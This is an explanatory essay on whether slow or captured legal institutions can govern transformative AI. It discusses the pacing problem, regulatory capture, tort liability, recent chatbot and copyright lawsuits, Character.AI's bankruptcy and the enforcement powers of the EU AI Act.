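# Can existing legal institutions govern transformative AI, and what happens when lawmakers are captured or corrupt?

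## Slow law and captured lawmakers: the two problems

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), through statutes, regulators, courts, technical standards and international agreements. Most of the institutions involved are older than the technology. American federal regulation, for example, began with railways, banking and food safety, and the agencies and procedures that developed around those industries now also have to deal with AI.

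Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers increasingly rank the technology with steam power, electricity and the internet, as Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a study of how to compare AI bills. Lawmakers who worry about the largest risks tend to focus on frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

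There are two main reasons to doubt that existing institutions can govern transformative AI. The first is that a law that takes years to pass may be out of date by the time it does. The second is that, even with plenty of time, a government may write poor rules because it does not understand AI, because the AI industry has too much influence over it, or because its officials stand to profit.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

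The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, helped to establish the term with a 2011 book. In a 2021 essay for the Carnegie Council, *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he recalls discussions from about 2006 in which some participants insisted that only hard law, meaning legally binding rules, could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no hard law specific to nanotechnology. Congress may have been slow, or it may have thought the older laws on chemicals and medicines were good enough.

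David Collingridge described a related difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harm, he reasoned, people must know that the harm is coming while they can still change the technology, and this is seldom the case. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the first half of the dilemma: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. The dilemma would remain even if a parliament could pass a law quickly, because the members would not yet know what to put in it.

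The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, calls this same bind the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Lawmakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave the public open to serious harm.

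### How far AI moves while a bill is pending

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the pace of AI progress. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives an AI model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the person's.

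Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the length of tasks the best AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. If a legislature needs two years to take a bill from first draft to force, and the trend holds, that length will double about 6.7 times (24 ÷ 3.6) in the meantime. When the law takes effect, the best models will be able to complete tasks about a hundred times (2^6.7) as long as those the drafters had in mind.

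Part of such a rise has already happened. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Those two figures alone imply a doubling roughly every four months, a little slower than METR's fitted trend. The result of the sum depends heavily on the rate:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
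|---|---|---|
| 3.24 months (10% shorter) | 7.4 | about 170-fold |
| 3.6 months (METR's figure) | 6.7 | about 100-fold |
| 3.96 months (10% longer) | 6.1 | about 67-fold |
| 12 months | 2 | 4-fold |

The 10% margin comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis that allows for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizon estimates were less certain, and one kind of systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate matters more to a lawmaker than the horizon at any given time, so the result is fairly reassuring about using the figure here.

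A hundredfold increase in task length is not a hundredfold increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond half an hour. A jump from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a jump from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.

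Test results also may not carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's trend with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report from AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure was also growing much more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

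If Naam is right, the hundredfold figure overstates what changes in practice. But the last row of the table shows that even if the length of task AI can handle in real work doubled only once a year, it would still grow fourfold in the time it takes to pass a two-year bill.

Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They give compute thresholds as an example of how rules can become outdated. Some rules, including the European Union's AI Act, use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide which developers have extra safety duties. This worked reasonably well when developers improved their models mainly by using more computation in training. Developers now also use inference-time scaling, which means letting a finished model use more computation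 on each answer by working through intermediate steps. This makes the model more capable without increasing its training computation, so a threshold fixed in a statute may not cover it.

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes large gains that AI had made by 2025 on difficult science and mathematics tests, largely without bigger training runs. The paper explains why they had started to issue interim updates to their safety assessment. A yearly cycle had proved too slow even for a panel of scientists, who did not have to persuade a parliament.

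Marchant's answer to the pacing problem is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly. Soft law can appear quickly because nobody has to vote it through, and it can still influence behaviour. The top stem cell journals, for instance, expect researchers to show that they keep to agreed standards before publishing their work. But a firm that dislikes soft law can often ignore it. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. Marchant also concedes that guidelines work best when every company gains from following them, and that AI guidelines often ask companies to give up profit.

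### Why a small industry can outweigh a large public

Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost five AI firms $2 billion each and save 200 million people $100 each. The firms would lose $10 billion and the public would gain $20 billion, so by this measure the rule is worth having.

A firm has far more reason to fight over the rule than a citizen does. A firm that could lower the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point would save $20 million on average, so any lobbying campaign that achieves this for less pays for itself. A citizen has at most $100 at stake. If writing to a legislator raised the rule's chance of passing by one in a million, which is a generous estimate, the citizen could expect to gain at most a hundredth of a cent.

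If each citizen gave one dollar, they would have a fund of $200 million, which would be a good investment if it improved the rule's chances by more than one percentage point. But the rule would protect everyone equally, whether or not they had paid, so each person does better by keeping the dollar and hoping that others give. The five firms face the same temptation, but they can settle the matter in one meeting.

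The economist Mancur Olson worked out this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Stigler (1971) applied it to regulation, arguing that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can prohibit, compel, take money or give it, so it is a possible resource or threat to every industry. Stigler therefore analysed regulation in terms of demand and supply. Industries want it when it raises their incomes, and the political process lets relatively small groups obtain it. As ProMarket (2021) explains, he took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers, who are numerous and poorly informed.

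This became the theory of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers its rules or its regulator towards its own interest and away from the public's. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase in the article. Capture does not require a crime. Carvão and colleagues list three ordinary routes: the industry knows more than the officials do, people move between regulator and firm through the "revolving door", and large companies influence which questions reach the agenda.

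*George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a retrospective in ProMarket, lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with overclaiming. Large, scattered publics do sometimes win. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 despite car makers' resistance, only months before Stigler's article appeared. A rule may also be worth having even if industry influenced it, and the retrospective rejects the inference that regulation must always be worse than the problem it addresses.

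The economist Sam Peltzman takes a middle position, which the blog Conversable Economist (2022) summarises. American drug regulation requires costly proof that a medicine is safe and effective, which large firms can afford much more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Both sets of rules could benefit the public overall and still favour the biggest companies. An AI safety law could easily do the same, so a leading AI firm's support is weak evidence against a bill, and its opposition is weak evidence for it.

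### Slowness, ignorance, capture and corruption

Four different failures can leave a country with bad AI law or none.

Slowness is the simplest. The lawmakers know roughly what they want and finish too late.

In the case of ignorance, lawmakers finish in time but misjudge the technology. AI makes this likely because developers hold much of the relevant knowledge. Bengio and colleagues note that much of what developers know about a model's training data, safety problems during development and internal test results stays undisclosed. Even outsiders with good access face this problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the AI company Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but kept a right to redact non-public information. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. Anthropic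 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a sound reason, but a legislator who wants to rely on the conclusions must take much of the reasoning on trust.

Captured officials may be quick and well informed, but their rules still serve the industry. Corruption is the use of public office for private gain, such as taking a bribe or making a decision that raises the value of a family business. Political scientists use the term "state capture" for cases where firms or individuals shape the laws themselves through private payments or favours to officials, and they try to measure it with surveys.

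People often confuse slow lawmaking with capture because the two can look the same from outside. When a bill sits in committee for two years, members may be waiting for expert evidence or for a lobbyist's amendments, and it is hard to tell which from the length of the delay. Legislatures can also move fast when enough members want to. In 2008, Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's first proposal. When an AI bill takes years, procedure may be only part of the explanation.

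A remedy for one problem can worsen the other. Speeding up lawmaking, for example, can make capture easier. Public consultation, committee hearings, impact assessments and court review all take time, but they also let people outside the government read a draft and object to it. A parliament that hands the whole matter to a minister saves months, but a company that wants a favourable rule then has to persuade only one office instead of several hundred members. Some cuts would still reduce the industry's advantage, because a long process also suits whoever can afford lawyers at each stage. Reformers therefore have to find out who uses each step before deciding whether to cut it.

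The quickest way for a regulator to learn about frontier models is to hire people from the companies that build them or ask those companies for advice, but both are common routes to capture. Banning such hiring would protect the regulator's independence but leave it knowing less. Measures against corruption, such as audits and second signatures, slow decisions down. Making rules easy to amend also lets a company that loses this year try again every year until it wins.

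Some people draw the opposite lesson and welcome slow law. In *AI v. the Law*, a short post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Long reports the view that the law's failure to keep up is good because it leaves no regulation to capture. But the five firms in the example above wanted no rule at all rather than a favourable one, and a legislature that never acts gives them that. The argument is stronger against particular kinds of law, such as an expensive licence that only the largest firms could obtain. In that case, having no law may be the less captured outcome.

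### Five tests of adequate AI law

Because the failures differ, calling an institution "good" or "bad" doesn't show which ones it has. Five questions can distinguish them in a court or a ministry as well as in a parliament.

- **Speed.** Does the rule take effect while it still fits the technology?
- **Knowledge.** Do the officials understand what they are regulating, and can they check what the companies tell them?
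- **Independence.** Can they decide against the firms they regulate, and against their own financial interests?
- **Power to enforce.** Do they have the legal authority, staff and penalties to make a powerful company comply?
- **Ability to correct mistakes.** Can they find out that a rule is failing and change it without starting again from nothing?

The last of these is close to Collingridge's own advice. Because nobody can foresee all of a technology's effects, he argued for decisions that people can reverse when they turn out badly.

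Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. Many of Marchant's soft law programmes would do well on speed and correction, but most would fail on enforcement. A regulator with excellent staff but no power to fine anyone would also fail on enforcement.

The tests cover how institutions work, but not what the rules should aim for. A call for "enlightened" AI law depends on some view of the public interest, and people disagree about that for reasons unrelated to capture. Carvão and colleagues describe two camps in the American debate. One credits the light regulation of the 1990s with creating the modern internet economy and wants the same for AI. The other blames the lack of social media regulation for harm to mental health and democracy, and wants precautions this time. Carvão and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in 1990 that regulators can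 pay too much attention to vivid risks and neglect others.

Even the example of the five firms contains a judgement of this kind. It treats the rule as worth having because $20 billion is more than $10 billion. That comparison counts a dollar to a company the same as a dollar to a household, and it leaves out anything without a price. Someone who expected the firms to spend their $10 billion on medical research might reject the rule even if nobody had lobbied them. A company that opposes a licensing bill may be protecting its profits, and it may also sincerely agree with voters who think licences do more harm than good. A critic who dislikes the result still needs evidence about who paid, who drafted the amendments and who had access to the officials to show that the bill failed because of capture.

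## Courts and general law: can old rules cover AI?

A person injured by an AI system can sue the company behind it even if no legislature has passed an AI law. Tort law covers wrongful injuries, contract law covers broken promises, and fraud law covers deliberate deception. In the United States and other common-law countries, judges built up much of this law case by case over centuries, and it applies to new products from the day they go on sale. If these old rules are good enough, the pacing problem and the quality of the legislature matter much less.

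In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, argues that old rules can usually cover AI. He describes the article as "a defense of doing less".

### Dickinson's case against special AI laws

Dickinson argues that tort liability depends on what someone did wrong and seldom on the tool they used. His example is defamation. OpenAI's ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. No human wrote the sentence, but defamation has never required a human author. In 1983, a Georgia court allowed libel liability against a telephone company whose directory had misprinted a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Dickinson would hold an AI company liable if a defective design produced the falsehood, or if the company learned of the falsehood and kept publishing it.

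The cause of some accidents is harder to identify. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, and no engineer may be able to say which part of the system went wrong. Dickinson lists several ways for courts to deal with this. They can presume negligence in the kinds of accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence. A federal court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars go ahead even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify a precise software bug. Courts can also impose strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes comparing the harm an AI system causes with the average harm that humans and other AI systems cause when doing the same task.

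Dickinson also doubts that legislators could do better if they tried. He relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge exists only in pieces scattered among people dealing with their own circumstances. To regulate self-driving cars well, lawmakers would have to understand sensors and machine learning. They would also need to know how much risk people in each town accept, how they weigh safety against convenience, and what the local roads and weather are like. Officials could never collect all this local knowledge. They could in principle collect the engineering facts, though asking the companies for them invites capture.

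This argument is most convincing where the people who bear a risk also choose it, as car buyers do when they weigh price against safety. Someone who never uses AI but dies in an epidemic it helped start had no such choice, and no market price reflected how much risk that person would accept. Judges also lack the scattered knowledge Hayek described. They have the facts of a real accident, which a legislator writing in advance lacks, but only after it has happened.

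Finally, Dickinson argues that a new statute reopens settled rules to negotiation, which invites capture and favours the biggest companies. For example, after Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state and another, Mastodon, said it lacked the means to comply. He adds that agencies rarely update such rules once they are out of date, because procedure and legal risk have built up around rulemaking, a problem known as ossification. He accepts that new technology sometimes calls for new law, but wants the changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

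### Comics, elevators and computer crime

Dickinson finds a pattern of wonder, fear and overreaction. The Catholic Church at first praised the printing press, then demanded approval of new books before publication. The English Crown licensed printers. In 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime and a Senate subcommittee held hearings, American publishers adopted a strict code to head off regulation.

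These cases, in which the authorities feared ideas, are a good warning against censoring chatbots, but they are less informative about products that can injure people. Elevators are a closer comparison for such products. Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854, yet customers refused to ride the passenger elevator that a department store installed there three years later. Courts applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to the new machines. Legislatures added more specific rules, some of them silly. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people, a rule that Dickinson suspects pleased the operators' union.

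But some elevator statutes sensibly required safety clutches and automatic doors. General law also covered elevators, but it often left victims with no claim against the manufacturer. Dickinson notes that in 1895 a Wisconsin court rejected a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. New York's highest court abandoned that rule in 1916, in a case about a defective car wheel, but other states took decades to follow.

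The list also omits technologies that justified the fear. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the medicine for safety. Federal officials could prosecute only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress began requiring evidence that new drugs were safe.

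Dickinson uses the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking statute of 1986, as his case study of a technology-specific law. He includes it among his examples of how officials' incentives can differ from the public's interest, and its history fits. The Act forbids people to use a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and Congress left prosecutors to decide much of what those phrases meant. In 2008 they charged a Missouri woman, Lori Drew, over a fake profile on the social network MySpace, on the theory that breaking the site's terms of service was a federal crime. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours, but the judge then acquitted her. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), 35 years after it was passed. It ruled that a police officer who searched a licence plate database in return for money had not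 broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database.

Yet Congress had a reason to legislate. In 1977, Virginia's highest court overturned the conviction of a student who had used a university's computer without permission, because he had taken computer time and the state's theft laws covered only physical goods. The legislature had to change those laws. Judges are especially reluctant to stretch criminal law, because people should be able to know in advance what counts as a crime. The argument for general law is therefore much weaker for crimes than for civil claims.

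### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a partly similar position by forecasting how AI will spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to have large effects, but over decades. After a laboratory builds a capable model, other firms still have to turn it into products, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals and airlines to adopt AI especially slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and existing regulators demand evidence.

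If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, courts and regulators have time to adapt, and most rules can apply to whoever uses AI for a particular purpose. They are less hostile to regulation than Dickinson is. For example, they support incident reporting and better defences against cyberattacks, but they oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies because that would concentrate power.

Naam found that companies' actual use of AI lags far behind METR's trend, which gives this view some support. But slow average adoption is less reassuring about rare disasters, because one reckless user can do great harm while most hospitals are still running trials. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that society should strengthen its defences against such users. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield rejects their premise, arguing that transformative AI is not a normal technology.

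### Three lawsuits

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of conversations with its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

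The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. According to their complaint, ChatGPT helped him plan his death, and OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

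In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, filed in August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their work to train its models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of more than seven million pirated copies was not. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

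The courts did fairly well on speed and independence. Garcia got a major ruling seven months after she sued, the authors got one ten months after they sued, and both judges decided important points against wealthy companies. Courts can also help with the knowledge problem by ordering defendants to hand over internal documents.

The companies also changed their products, but only partly because of the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raine suit. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, when it also faced questions from regulators and a proposed federal ban. Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued, so Alsup's ruling confirmed a change already under way.

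Cases that settle do less to clarify the law for everyone else. Garcia settled before a higher court ruled on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, and Conway's decision does not bind other judges. Alsup's ruling does not bind them either. Two days after it, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court criticised him for giving too little weight to the harm that AI-generated text could do to the market for books.

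The authors also had an advantage over the bereaved parents. The Copyright Act sets a range of damages, up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so the authors did not have to prove how much each pirated copy had cost them. At the maximum rate, Anthropic would have owed more than $70 billion. Parents have no set range of damages to rely on, and they must prove that a chatbot caused their child's death. *Bartz* therefore supports Dickinson's view that a general law can handle AI, but much of the case's force came from the large damages set by statute.

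### When the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell analysed when lawsuits make companies careful. Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because each company can then choose the cheapest effective precaution. It also tends to cost less to run, since courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while a regulator supervises everyone.

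Safety rules set in advance work better than liability when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when it would probably escape a lawsuit. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly among them, takes years to appear or is hard to trace to its source.

AI developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability, but the size of the possible harm counts against it. Suppose a firm's new model has a 1% risk of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $500 million precaution would remove that risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth twice its cost.

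But the firm is worth only $10 billion, and a court cannot collect more than that. Its expected liability is therefore $100 million (1% × $10 billion). By skipping the precaution, the firm saves $400 million on average and leaves the public with $900 million of expected harm. It does so even if it knows that a court would find it negligent. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it caused.

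| Firm's worth | Expected liability | Does the precaution pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | No |
| $50 billion | $500 million | Breaks even |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

These figures assume that victims always win. If victims had only an even chance of proving the firm responsible, the firm would have to be worth $100 billion to break even. The calculation also leaves out reputation and conscience, which may lead managers to take precautions that liability alone would not.

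The largest AI companies are worth far more than $100 billion, so they could pay for this disaster. But none could compensate the victims of the worst disasters, such as a pandemic comparable to COVID-19, which the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 would cost the United States about $16 trillion.

### Who pays after Character.AI's bankruptcy?

At a much smaller scale, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

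The lawsuits probably did not bankrupt Character.AI on their own. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. By August 2026, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays these figures from Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), which took them from the chief executive's declaration.

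Two buyers have since won the auction, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. The cash part of the platform bid is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

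Even if Disney pays entirely in cash, the total is $44.7 million, which is less than the bankrupt company's debts. Lenders with security over its assets and the professionals running the bankruptcy normally get paid first. People with injury claims usually share what remains with the other unsecured creditors.

They may have no claim on the new owner either. The court-approved *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware has interpreted the power to make such sales broadly. In 2003, it let the buyer of the airline TWA take the business free of TWA employees' discrimination claims. Smirks and Pangs would still be liable for any harm it itself causes.

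The amount the plaintiffs will receive is unknown. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings it reviewed about how the lawsuits would be treated. Insurance may cover some claims, and Google could pay almost any judgment if a court held it responsible. In August 2024, two months before Garcia became the first of these plaintiffs to sue, Google hired the company's founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed its technology and bought out its investors.

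The sale also raises a question of public interest, and attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia have filed a notice in the case. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, urges the court to pause the sale of data and models until it knows whether the company had the right to collect the underlying data. The company replies that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data, but this does not settle what happens to models already trained on such data. The plaintiffs face a trade-off, because a delay could protect other children but reduce the money available to pay claims. The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

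### Compulsory insurance and near misses

One remedy is to make AI developers carry insurance, as most American states require of drivers. In the example above, an insurer covering the full $100 billion would have to charge at least $1 billion. If it waived that premium for a firm that took the $500 million precaution, the firm would save money by being careful.

An insurer can only do this if it can estimate the risk, and it has no record of past AI catastrophes to work from. It also needs enough money to pay claims. A 1957 statute requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance, and they now also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion, and the statute caps the operators' liability at roughly that amount. Dickinson prefers people to insure themselves against accidents that were nobody's fault. That could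 compensate victims, but it would give developers no reason to be more careful.

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed punitive damages for near misses as another remedy. A court would set the damages for a small accident partly according to the disaster it could have been. Suppose the flaw in the example also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $10 million of harm, and the same precaution would prevent both. The firm's expected liability must rise by $400 million before the precaution pays. Punitive damages of $4 billion after the smaller accident would add that amount (10% × $4 billion), and a $10 billion firm could afford to pay them.

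American courts would probably refuse such an award today. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Here they would be 400 times the harm. The idea has some basis in existing law, because the Court accepted in an earlier case that judges may consider the harm that misconduct could have caused. But the method still fails if a disaster comes without a smaller accident first.

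Compulsory insurance needs a statute, and damages on this scale would probably need one too. Dickinson's general law is not enough by itself, so a solution still depends on a legislature that may be slow or captured.

### Does the law already protect the companies?

Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, is much more pessimistic about general law. In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), he argues that much of what companies do to escape responsibility is lawful. He cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that corporations move easily across borders while small, underfunded enforcement agencies cannot. Governments also buy AI surveillance tools, which gives them a reason to keep the details secret, and trade secret laws help them do so.

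The Character.AI case supports much of this. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested, confidential settlements keep evidence from the public, and a bankruptcy sale can separate a product from the claims against it. Companies get these protections without bribing an official or lobbying for an AI bill. The protections have legitimate purposes. Limited liability encourages investment, and buyers pay more for a business without old claims, which can help the victims too. But a country that relies on general law to govern AI also gives AI companies these protections.

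Veitch goes further and predicts that autonomous AI will move beyond the distinction between legal and illegal, a condition he calls "a-legality". He argues that applying legal norms to AI systems is a category mistake, because they are not legal persons and sanctions do not influence them. His argument is less persuasive when a company sells the system. Judge Conway could treat the app as a product and its maker as the defendant, so she did not have to decide whether a chatbot had intentions.

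His argument is stronger for AI agents that control their own funds and run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger with no central operator. There may be no company able to switch such an agent off. A court could still pursue the people who launched it, if someone could identify them and they had enough money to pay.

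## The EU AI Act: overtaken in drafting, postponed in force

The European Union (EU) did the opposite of what Dickinson recommends. Its AI Act is a long statute about a single technology, and it requires companies to follow rules before any harm occurs. This avoids a weakness of lawsuits, which usually come after the damage and in which plaintiffs cannot collect more than the defendant owns. But lawmakers who act in advance have to guess what the technology will look like when their rules take effect.

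### A product safety law meets ChatGPT

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Act took its method from EU product safety law, which covers goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. That law sets general requirements, manufacturers check their products against them before sale, and national inspectors deal with unsafe goods that reach the market.

The European Commission sorted uses of AI by risk. The high-risk uses listed on its *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting job applications and helping decide who gets a loan. A company that sells software for these uses must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring, and barely regulates most other uses.

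This method works when someone can say what a product is for. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal, and the model behind it could draft a poem, write computer code or rank job applicants. The proposal had no rules for such a model. National governments had already begun to draft some, and the European Parliament added its own version in June 2023. That November, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with voluntary codes. Two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, had lobbied against binding rules. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules but reserved the strictest ones for the most capable models.

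The final Act therefore has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission (2024) describes as "designed to perform a wide variety of tasks". Their developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Bengio and colleagues' objection to compute thresholds applies here, but the Commission can change the threshold without a new statute and can also classify a model below it as posing systemic risk.

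The Act came into force in August 2024, 39 months after the proposal. The duties on model developers began in August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Even if the length of tasks AI can handle doubled only once a year, it would have grown about thirteenfold in those 44 months.

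But a faster legislature might have done worse. If the EU had passed it in the autumn of 2022, the Act would have had few or no rules for the models that now matter most. The drafters had designed it in 2021 around the AI products they could see, an example of the ignorance Collingridge described. The slow procedure gave Parliament time to notice the gap.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

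The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the Office's powers in the order it is likely to use them.

The Office can first demand documents, such as a developer's reports on a model and its summary of the training data. If these are not enough, or if the Office's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to evaluate it. The developer must give them access, which can include the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

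These powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph also points out that the Commission imposes these fines itself. By contrast, enforcement of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, depends on national authorities, and critics have accused some of them of doing too little.

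Whether a fine makes a company careful depends on how likely the company thinks the fine is. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Suppose a precaution that would prevent a breach costs €500 million. The fine alone would justify the precaution only if the developer saw at least an 83% chance (500 ÷ 600) of receiving the maximum. An order to withdraw the model could cost much more if the developer earned a large part of its income in Europe.

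The Office prefers to begin with private talks with developers. The European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not sufficient. The talks are quick and help officials learn how the models work, but because they are private, outsiders cannot tell whether the regulator is being patient or has been captured.

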